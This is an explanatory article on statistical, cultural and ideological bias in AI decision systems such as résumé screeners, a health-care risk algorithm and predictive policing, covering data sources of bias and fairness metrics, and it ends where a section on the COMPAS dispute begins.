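# Statistical, cultural and ideological bias in AI decision systems, and how each is identified and filtered

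## What counts as bias in an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that uses a learned model to score, rank, recommend or decide, either alone or together with a person. Banks use these systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and employers to sort job applicants. Bias is a systematic deviation of a system's outputs from a stated standard. For example, a score may run too low for applicants from one country, a chatbot may treat American customs as universal, or an answer about taxes may lean towards one party. These faults have different causes, and correcting one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

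Many of the known cases come from hiring. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* cites an estimate that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies use AI somewhere in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. In an invented example, an employer with offices in several countries receives more applications than its recruiters can read, so it buys a tool that scores them. The tool's faults resemble ones that researchers have looked for in real models.

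### From application to decision

The older kind of screening tool is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes such as "suitable" and "unsuitable". Building one starts with a choice of what to predict. The employer wants good employees, but no database has a column for that, so the developer picks a recorded outcome, the label, to stand in for it: last year's performance rating, say, or whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. The developer then gathers past applications with their labels and turns each application into numbers, such as years of experience or the presence of certain words. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In a simple model the score of an applicant with features x₁ to xₙ is

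s = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where each weight w sets how much a feature counts, b shifts every score up or down, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. (Engineers call b the "bias", which helps nobody.) The score decides nothing by itself. The employer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.6, and interviews everyone above it. Some recruiters treat the result as advice, and others never open a rejected file.

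Newer tools are built on a large language model. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, then fine-tunes it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions with good responses to them. In preference training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind that earn high ratings. None of these stages need involve job applications. The employer may contribute only a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the system prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give an applicant a phone interview.

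In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymized résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models, acting either as a regular recruiter or as a senior expert, estimated a salary for every version, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The male versions received a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1% and 2.8%, while the job lists differed only slightly in their number of managerial posts. Some of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions also included adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic". Even so, an auditor who had looked only at the job lists would have reached a different verdict on the same models.

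A language model also gives an employer less to inspect than a classifier does. With a classifier, the employer can examine the labels, which come from its own records, and the threshold that somebody chose. A language model's "yes" comes from its general training and a paragraph of instructions, neither of which records who did well in the job.

### One word, several meanings

To a statistician, bias belongs to an estimator, a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

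Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

which is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many repeated samples. Fairness does not come into it, and statisticians often accept some bias on purpose. The average squared error of an estimate equals its squared bias plus its variance, meaning how much it jumps from sample to sample, so a little bias can pay for itself.

Suppose 60% of applicants with a vocational diploma from a small country would succeed in the job, against 40% of applicants overall, and the screening tool's data include only ten people with that diploma. The success rate among those ten is an unbiased estimate of the group's true rate, but its typical error is 15.5 percentage points. A cautious developer blends it with the overall rate, giving the group's own rate a weight of n/(n + 10), where n is the number of its members in the data. With ten people, the two rates count equally.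 The blended estimate averages 50%, which is ten points too low, but its typical error falls to 12.6 points because it varies half as much. With a thousand diploma holders, the same formula would give an estimate within a quarter of a point of the truth on average. The developer's choice is statistically defensible, but it underrates these applicants because the data include so few of them.

Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" for the assumptions that a learner needs in order to generalise at all. For example, an application form with five yes-or-no questions can be filled in 32 ways. If the developer has labels of "suitable" or "unsuitable" for 20 of them, 2¹², or 4,096, different rules fit those labels perfectly, and for any of the other 12 forms exactly half of these rules give "suitable". The learner can choose between the two answers only by using an assumption from outside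 the data, such as that similar forms deserve similar answers, so this kind of bias cannot be removed from a working system. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, made this argument in a 1980 report on why learning programs need biases.

In ordinary speech, bias means unfairness. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, traces how a word for the difference between expected and true values took on that sense. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum explicitly brought that sense into computing in 1996, when they reserved "bias" for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. American law recognises disparate treatment and disparate impact, which Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*,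 written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Disparate treatment is worse treatment of a person because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. Courts have no uniform way of measuring either.

Bias means very different things in different areas of AI research. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 papers with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that occur together. They kept 18 topics that human coders found coherent and relevant. In optimisation, bias is a preference that the designer adds so that a search reaches good solutions sooner. In brain imaging, it is a smooth distortion in the scan. In computer vision, it can be the human habit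 of looking at the centre of a picture, which researchers build in to improve their predictions of where people look. Jarrahi and colleagues class only three of the 18 topics as social and ethical bias. They distinguish a technical conception of bias (persistent divergence from accuracy) from a "sociotechnical" one (unfair outcomes for social groups), and find that many topics mix the two.

Some of that divergence arises because "bias" has different meanings. The search included any AI paper with "bias" in its title, abstract or keywords. A specialist in scanner distortions and a discrimination lawyer use the word for different things, so their definitions don't conflict. Confusion is harmful when both senses apply to one system. In research on unbalanced datasets, for example, the engineer measures accuracy on rare cases, which may be members of a minority. The OECS, an online encyclopedia,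 includes both "unjust" and "inaccurate" performance in a single definition of algorithmic bias.

*A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026), written for the journal *Judicature*, distinguishes three senses of bias that lawyers encounter in court: a tendency towards the intended result, statistical error, and discrimination. It uses a weighted die as an illustration. A gambler who secretly rolls the die cheats the other players, but pupils could build an identical one and wrong no one if their teacher had promised them all a better grade for rolling sixes by any method they liked.

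### Deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, and the kind of standard determines the kind of bias. An estimate can deviate from a true population value, a judgment from a moral norm, and a procedure from the law. A self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but considerable bias relative to traffic across the United States. We therefore learn very little from a claim that a system is biased until we know which standard is being used.

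The standards can also conflict. Suppose sex helps predict who will leave a job within a year, perhaps because the firm treats women badly, but the law forbids using it. A screening tool that uses sex may predict departures correctly for both men and women but break the law, while a tool that ignores it obeys the law but misjudges both groups. Danks and London call such cases forced choices. These cases also count against the *Judicature* primer's claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, because a score can match the facts and still be discriminatory if the objection is to the information used to produce it.

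*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) argues that the definition is too inclusive and draws on the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defines bias as a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm, typically one that demands symmetry. On this view, a system is biased if swapping two things changes the result when it should not. The most common audit, the matched-pair test, checks for this by giving a system two inputs that differ in one feature and comparing the outputs. Kelly's definition also covers faults that harm no social group. For example, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that when a language model compares two résumés, their order significantly alters which one it picks. But someone still has to decide which swaps should make no difference. Changing an applicant's name should not affect the score, but replacing a nursing degree with a law degree should, at least at a hospital. The more useful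 part of the criticism is the requirement that bias be systematic, which excludes random mistakes that cancel out over many cases.

A more worrying objection is that if every bias is relative to a standard, a vendor can answer any complaint by picking a standard that its product meets. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which adopts the same definition, concedes that what looks like bias in one setting may be intentional alignment in another. Official standards also change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The definition cannot prevent any of this, but it does require people to state what they are comparing with, so that others can challenge the choice. It also does not establish that a given deviation does harm, which *Large Language Models are Biased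 Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) treats as the real question.

For systems that judge people or inform them, three standards do most of the work, and each defines a type of bias:

- **Statistical bias** is systematic error in estimating something about people or cases, often larger for some groups than for others. The standard is a true quantity.
- **Cultural bias** is the treatment of one culture's language, knowledge or norms as the default for everyone. The standard is the norms of the population that the system serves.
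- **Ideological bias** is the favouring of one side of a contested political or moral question, in content, in emphasis or in willingness to help. The standard is a balance between positions.

Statistical bias is the easiest of the three to measure, cultural bias is harder, and ideological bias is the hardest. To check a hiring system for statistical bias, an employer could in principle hire a random sample of applicants and see who succeeds. For cultural bias, a survey can establish a population's norms once somebody has decided whose norms count. For ideological bias, a balance between positions can't be measured until somebody decides which positions to include and how much weight to give each.

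### The screening tool fails in three ways

By the first standard, the tool is biased against holders of the rare diploma because it underestimates their chances by ten points. Real data can produce cruder bias. In a case that became public in 2018, Amazon's experimental résumé ranker learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). The model had learned from hiring records that were mostly of men.

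The tool's second failure is in how it scores cover letters. It gives high marks to applicants who write that they personally turned a department around, and lower marks to equally able applicants who credit their team, as is polite where they live. The closest evidence is from job interviews. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, score transcripts from 100 British-based and 100 Indian job seekers after replacing names and places with placeholders. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every measure, even after the researchers allowed for features such as vocabulary and sentence length. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal another gender, caste or region made no significant difference, so the models were reacting to something in the answers themselves.

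The cause of the gap remains unclear. The Indian speakers were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university, while half of the British-based group were 30 or older and presumably had more work experience to draw on. Some of the gap may therefore accurately reflect weaker answers. But the scoring sheet deserves as much attention as the models, because one of its four measures was self-promotion. Even a model that followed the sheet exactly would mark modest speakers down, because the cultural default would be in the instructions.

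Thirdly, the tool takes points off for volunteering for one party but not for the same work for its rival. This failure is the most hypothetical, but two experiments come close to it. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), a language model rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 résumés to express either trust in AI or professional scepticism about it, leaving the candidates' qualifications unchanged. The screening models disfavoured the sceptics. An employer might reply that enthusiasm for AI is relevant to the job, but it is harder to say that about party membership. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), language models labelled political statements with and without the names of Austrian parties attached. They judged the statements more positively under a Green or Social Democratic name and more negatively under a conservative or far-right one. In an earlier study, human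 coders of statements on immigration had reacted only to the Greens and the far right. Some of the effect in the models may not be prejudice, since a party's name is some evidence of what an ambiguous sentence means. The models tested are also old now. Still, a party label on a résumé could plausibly change its score.

### Overlaps and rival divisions

One fault can belong to more than one type of bias. If self-promotion has little to do with good work in the applicants' own country, the low marks for modest cover letters are prediction errors as well as a cultural imposition. But if the managers who write the performance ratings also favor self-promotion, modest employees really do receive lower ratings, and the tool predicts those ratings accurately. Comparing its predictions with the ratings then reveals no statistical bias, because the cultural bias is already in the ratings used as labels.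 Culture and ideology overlap too, since leading a church youth group is unremarkable in one country and a political signal in another.

Older schemes classify bias differently. Friedman and Nissenbaum divided it into three categories. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions and exists before the system is built. Technical bias comes from design constraints and choices. Emergent bias appears when the system is used with people or in conditions its designers did not plan for. Schwartz and colleagues, in the NIST document, also have three categories. Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, statistical and computational bias from unrepresentative data and faulty processing, and human bias from errors in people's thinking, such as a recruiter trusting a number on a screen too much.

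Both schemes sort biases by source, which helps in finding causes but is less useful for deciding whether a bias exists. The penalty for party volunteering might be preexisting, if it came from the training text, or technical, if it came from the design of preference training, but neither category shows that the complaint is about political balance. The word "statistical" can also cause confusion, because it refers to a source of bias in the NIST scheme and to a standard here. A prejudiced manager's unfair ratings, which are a human or systemic bias for NIST, can therefore produce a statistical bias in the scores. Danks and London define bias separately from its sources, of which they list five: the training data, the choice of information to use, the processing, the transfer of a system to a setting it was not built for, and the misreading of its output.

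### Where a filter can act

Filtering is any step that removes or reduces a bias, and it can happen at almost any point between the raw data and the final decision. Emory and Grossman divide filtering for learned models into the usual three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by adding more holders of the rare diploma. In-processing makes fairness part of what the algorithm optimises. Post-processing adjusts the scores or decisions afterwards. With a language model, the developer can also choose different examples for fine-tuning, change what raters reward in preference training, or intervene in the model's internal computations. The employer can rewrite the system prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) includes the sentence "We also do not want to be biased against political orientations" among its sample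 instructions.

The ways to address bias depend on who owns the model. An employer that rents a language model cannot change the model's training data and can work only with the prompt, the output and its own recruiters. It can still switch the tool off for countries where it has too few past applicants, or forbid recruiters to reject anyone based on the score alone. Danks and London point out that one bias can also offset another. If a developer knows how much the data understate a group's success, a deliberate skew in the processing can correct for it.

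Every such correction also needs a standard. Emory and Grossman warn that the size of an adjustment reflects the developer's assumptions, and compare the work to a Rubik's cube, on which solving one face disturbs the others. For example, the employer could delete every mention of party volunteering before the tool reads a résumé. The tool would then treat both parties' volunteers equally, but an applicant who had spent three years running a forty-person campaign office would appear to have no experience from that time.

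## How data, labels and feedback produce statistical bias

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use two invented cases to show that the common explanation for a biased model, that its data are biased, is too vague to act on. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, and it improves when she adds more. In the second, a colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians has a model that seldom rates women as suitable. Adding more women to his data changes nothing, because the model learned from human ratings that put women at a disadvantage, and the added women came with ratings of the same kind.

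Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of statistical bias, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the use of the finished model. Other lists are longer (*The Gold in Bias* has 30 types), but these seven cover most of the ways a score can be too high or too low for a group.

### The world and the sample

Historical bias already exists in the world, so it remains in the data even when sampling and measurement are perfect. Suresh and Guttag's example is word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Training on a large body of text, such as news articles, gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar contexts. "Nurse" ends up close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men, and embeddings trained on one decade's writing reflect that decade's stereotypes.

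A word embedding that reflects historical bias may accurately describe the text it was trained on. Historical bias becomes statistical bias when a model uses old data to make predictions after conditions have changed. Suppose an employer used to treat women badly, so many left within a year, but it has since reformed. A screening tool trained on the old records will overestimate how many women will leave now.

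Representation bias arises when the sample contains too few examples from part of the population the model will serve. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, when the picture comes from Pakistan or India. Training reduces total error, and errors on a rare kind of picture add little to that total. Random sampling doesn't solve this. If pregnant people are 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a perfect sample of 1,000 adults in that age range contains about 50 of them, and the model has to learn everything about pregnancy from those 50.

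### Outcomes that nobody sees

Earlier decisions leave a gap in the sample that is harder to close. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to, and a court learns whether defendants commit new crimes only if it releases them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. MIT Sloan describes a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman of nearly 90,000 applications that one Fortune 500 company received over 40 months. The company rejected roughly 95% of applicants on their résumés, and only 10% of the rest accepted a job, so it could observe the work of only about 450 people. Standard models learn from past outcomes, and nothing in their design favors interviewing the kinds of applicants on whom they have the least data. In the study, these models picked candidates whom the firm was more likely to hire, but they gave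 under 5% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, compared with 10% under the firm's own recruiters.

Missing outcomes are especially hard to handle in bail cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a released defendant may appear for trial or commit another crime, but detention prevents anyone from observing the outcome that the model is meant to predict. A detained defendant's appearance in court doesn't show whether they would have come if released, because the jail brings them. Developers can guess what would have happened, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method for doing so rests on unverifiable assumptions.

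Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that regularly retraining a model on accepted cases alone can push it as far from the right answer as its design permits. Their example, adapted here to hiring, has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would succeed if hired. Nine in ten have x = −1, and the rest have x = 1. The model has one weight, θ, which can range from 0 to a fixed maximum. It estimates an applicant's chance of success as σ(θx), and the employer hires everyone for whom θx is at least 0.

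If the employer could see every outcome, the best weight would be 0, which gives all applicants the same score and accepts them all. But with any starting weight above 0, the employer hires only the second kind of applicant. Every hire on record succeeds, so retraining raises θ to its ceiling. If the ceiling is 3, the model then gives the second kind a 95% chance of success and the first kind 5%. The model is deliberately too simple to represent the fact that everyone succeeds, so the proof shows how bad the error can get, not how often it occurs.

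The same gap affects testing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research that found that tests on approved loan applicants systematically misstate a credit model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

### Labels that stand for something else

Measurement bias occurs when a recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, or a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. If a company monitors one factory more closely than the rest, it will record more errors there even if the workers are equally careful. A model trained on those records will predict that its workers do worse work. Arrests are a flawed measure of crime for the same reason, because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

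Inputs, like labels, can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a 2026 review, reports that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can systematically misread patients with darker skin. It also reports that unequal ordering of laboratory tests can carry bias into models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

More data reduces the error from a small sample but doesn't correct wrong labels. In the rare diploma example, increasing the number of holders in the data from ten to a thousand reduces the typical sampling error in the estimated success rate to about 1.5 percentage points. But if prejudiced managers record one in six of the successful holders as failures, the estimate approaches 50% instead of the true 60%, and the larger sample only makes the employer more confident in the wrong number.

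### The health programme that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a faulty label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that picks patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

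The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes than White patients with the same predicted cost.

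The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending correctly has to give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

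This is also why ordinary checks missed the fault. The software predicted the recorded label, cost, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5%, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed the software.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. For each model, the table shows who was in the top 3% of patients and what that group accounted for.

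| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness therefore nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the models' ability to find costly or sick patients changed much less. The study's better-known figures, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a simulation rather than a retrained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

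The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it also tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Relabelling has limits, though, because the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and Suresh and Guttag warn that some groups receive fewer correct diagnoses. If Black patients are one of those groups, even the 26.7% figure is too low.

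Finding a bad label doesn't always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, applied to this case a method that compares how readily a model learns each label for each group. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to show which of the three labels distorted the result least. However, someone still has to think of an alternative label and collect the data for it.

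### Deleting the group variable

The cost software was not given patients' race, but leaving race out did not protect anyone. Joshua Loftus and colleagues explain one reason this so often fails in a paper reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. An address can predict race fairly accurately, and a person's choice of words may reveal their upbringing or gender.

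Suppose the employer's past staff came from two equally able groups of the same size, and managers rated the first group 70 on average and the second 60. The developer deletes the group column but keeps the postcode. Nine in ten members of the first group live in the north of the city, and nine in ten members of the second live in the south. The model learns that northerners average 69 and southerners 61. Its scores therefore average 68.2 for the first group and 61.8 for the second, preserving 6.4 of the original ten points of prejudice. The deletion also creates new errors, because members of the first group who live in the south now lose points for their neighbours' ratings. Deleting the postcode too would help, but schools, hobbies and phrasing can also indicate group membership. Amazon's résumé ranker, for example, marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

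A developer who rejects every input that could reflect bias may have little or nothing left to predict with. In the same reader, Matt Kusner and Loftus give the example of parole, where the number of previous offences is an obvious input but may reflect past racial bias in policing.

Inputs can also worsen the effect of a bad label even when they are not proxies for any group. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper, revisits the health programme to study how the choice of inputs affects who is selected. For example, patients who live far from a clinic may see doctors less often and so cost less, though they are just as ill. Adding distance as an input would then improve the software's predictions of cost but make it worse at finding sick people.

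### One model for everybody

Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model across groups when the same input means different things in each. Suresh and Guttag describe a study in which researchers hired community members to interpret Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Some phrases that would look aggressive elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, which a general-purpose language tool would misclassify.

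In the screening tool, the problem might appear in the weight for self-promotion. Suppose that a boastful cover letter is associated with a ten-point higher chance of success in one country and makes no difference in another, and that 80% of the data come from the first. If boasting is equally common in both, a single weight for both countries would be about eight points. Modest applicants in the second country would then score eight points lower than boastful ones, even though they are just as likely to succeed. In this case, deleting the country from the data makes the problem worse, because the model would need to know the country to treat the letters differently.

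Learning bias comes from choices about how to train a model. Some developers use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. Others prune the model, removing parts of it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Both choices tend to reduce accuracy most for rare groups. These groups have few records, so limiting each record's influence leaves the model little to learn from, and a pruned model retains the patterns it learned from the most common cases.

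### Testing and use

Evaluation bias can let a flawed model pass its tests. It occurs when the test data don't resemble the people the model will be used on, or when the performance measure hides poor results for a group. Images of dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% of IJB-A, two common datasets for testing facial analysis. A system that misjudged a third of those images in IJB-A would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. *The Gold in Bias* adds that overall performance can even rise while results for a subgroup get worse, so the choice of which groups to report separately can reverse the conclusion about whether the model improved. The usual response is to compare error rates by group.

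*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Errors this large can go unnoticed for a long time because a doctor sees one alert at a time and cannot judge the pattern. The figures cover patients as a whole, so they don't show whether any group fared worse.

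Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something other than its purpose, or respond to it in ways its developers did not expect. For example, courts have used scores designed to predict future offences to help set the length of sentences. Developers also cannot count on the people who read the scores to correct them. In the health programme, 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had enrolled people at random among those with the same score.

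### When decisions write the next dataset

The output of one round of decisions often becomes the training data for the next. For example, a police force might have one patrol to cover two areas with the same amount of crime. The patrol finds and records one crime a day in whichever area it visits. The north starts with 12 recorded crimes and the south with 10, perhaps because the patrol spent two more days in the north last month. If the force always sends the patrol to the area with more recorded crime, after 30 days the north has 42 and the south still has 10. The north now appears to have more than four times as much crime as the south, and new data can't correct this because the patrol never visits the south.

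Choosing patrol areas by lottery can still lead to very unequal policing of two areas with the same crime rate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a daily lottery in which each area's chance of being patrolled is proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. It models the lottery as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each area. Drawing a ball sends the patrol to that area, and finding a crime there adds a ball of the same colour. If crime is equal, the first area's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution, Beta(n₁, n₂), which depends only on n₁ and n₂, the numbers of crimes recorded in each area at the start, and not on the true crime rate. With one recorded crime in each area, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one of the two areas ends up with at least four fifths of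 the patrols.

If crime differs even slightly between areas, the outcome is more extreme. When a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures for drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to estimated drug use, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers could correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes found in heavily patrolled areas, a form of reweighting, but the correction depends on the remaining records tracking true crime.

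That assumption is doubtful, because some communities report less crime to the police than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the models used only victims' reports. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, whatever the true crime rate.

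Evidence from systems in use is more mixed than the theory. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup into PredPol, an American crime-prediction product. The investigation found that PredPol's predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly White. But Semsar and colleagues report that a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. The trial did not track where police concentrated over a long period, so it could have missed a feedback loop. And if the analysts worked from similarly skewed records, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the algorithm was fair.

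Semsar and colleagues' simulation compared predictive policing in Baltimore with the older practice of mapping hot spots from past crime. Both methods developed feedback loops during the 300 simulated days. The predictive models were more accurate and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they might become the more biased method over a longer run. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's method and an older mapping method both sent a larger average share of officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the result of an earlier simulation of drug crime in Oakland. A feedback loop amplifies any imbalance in the starting records, so a police force cannot infer from another city's results which of its own neighbourhoods will receive too many patrols.

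## Measuring statistical bias and why the measures conflict

An auditor can count a system's right and wrong decisions about each group to check whether it misjudges one more than another. A confusion table sorts these counts by what the system decided about people and what turned out to be true of them. Suppose the employer's screening tool has assessed 1,200 applicants from each of two countries, A and B, and the employer somehow knows who would have succeeded in the job.

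| | A: would succeed | A: would fail | B: would succeed | B: would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invites | 420 | 280 | 252 | 168 |
| Tool rejects | 180 | 320 | 108 | 672 |

In country A, the 420 suitable people the tool invites are true positives (TP), and the 280 unsuitable people it invites are false positives (FP). The 180 suitable people it rejects are false negatives (FN), and the 320 unsuitable people it rejects are true negatives (TN). The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 50% in A and 30% in B.

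### Five measures from one table

Dividing these counts in different ways gives different measures, and each one answers a question that an applicant might ask.

| Measure | Formula | An applicant's question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | How likely are people from my country to get an interview? | 58% | 35% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | I would do this job well. How likely is the tool to reject me? | 30% | 30% |
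| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | I would do this job badly. How likely am I to get an interview anyway? | 47% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | The tool picked me. How likely am I to succeed? | 60% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | The tool rejected me. How likely is it that I would have failed? | 64% | 86% |

The tool treats the two countries equally by two of these measures and unequally by the other three. Which errors do harm depends on how a tool is used. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable person an interview. In a criminal court, where a "positive" is someone expected to commit a crime, a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have committed one.

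Selection rates are the easiest to compare, because the auditor doesn't need to know who would have succeeded. The usual measure is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 35/58.3, or 0.60. US agency guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool fails this test, but it may still be legal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the leading case, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), in which a company promoted only staff with a high school diploma. The rule drastically limited promotions for Black employees, and the US Supreme Court struck it down because it had little relation to job performance. The same disparity would have been legal if the job had required a diploma.

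An employer can also equalize selection rates without selecting well. The tool would pass the four-fifths test if the employer invited another 140 people from B at random. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, requires both error rates to be the same in every group:

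FPR(A) = FPR(B) and FNR(A) = FNR(B)

An applicant might ask whether their chance of a wrong decision depends on where they come from. In the example, it does not for suitable applicants, but an unsuitable applicant from A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from B.

Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score s, it requires

P(success | score s, country A) = P(success | score s, country B)

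For an applicant who scored 70%, the question is whether that score means the same for them as for someone from another country. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the score to be accurate, so that about 70% of the people who score 70% succeed. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that without this requirement, a score that ranked everyone in reverse order would still pass.

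Calibrated scores can still have unequal predictive values. If most applicants invited from A score 90% and most applicants invited from B score 60%, a larger share of those invited from A will succeed, even though a given score means the same chance of success in both countries.

### The COMPAS dispute

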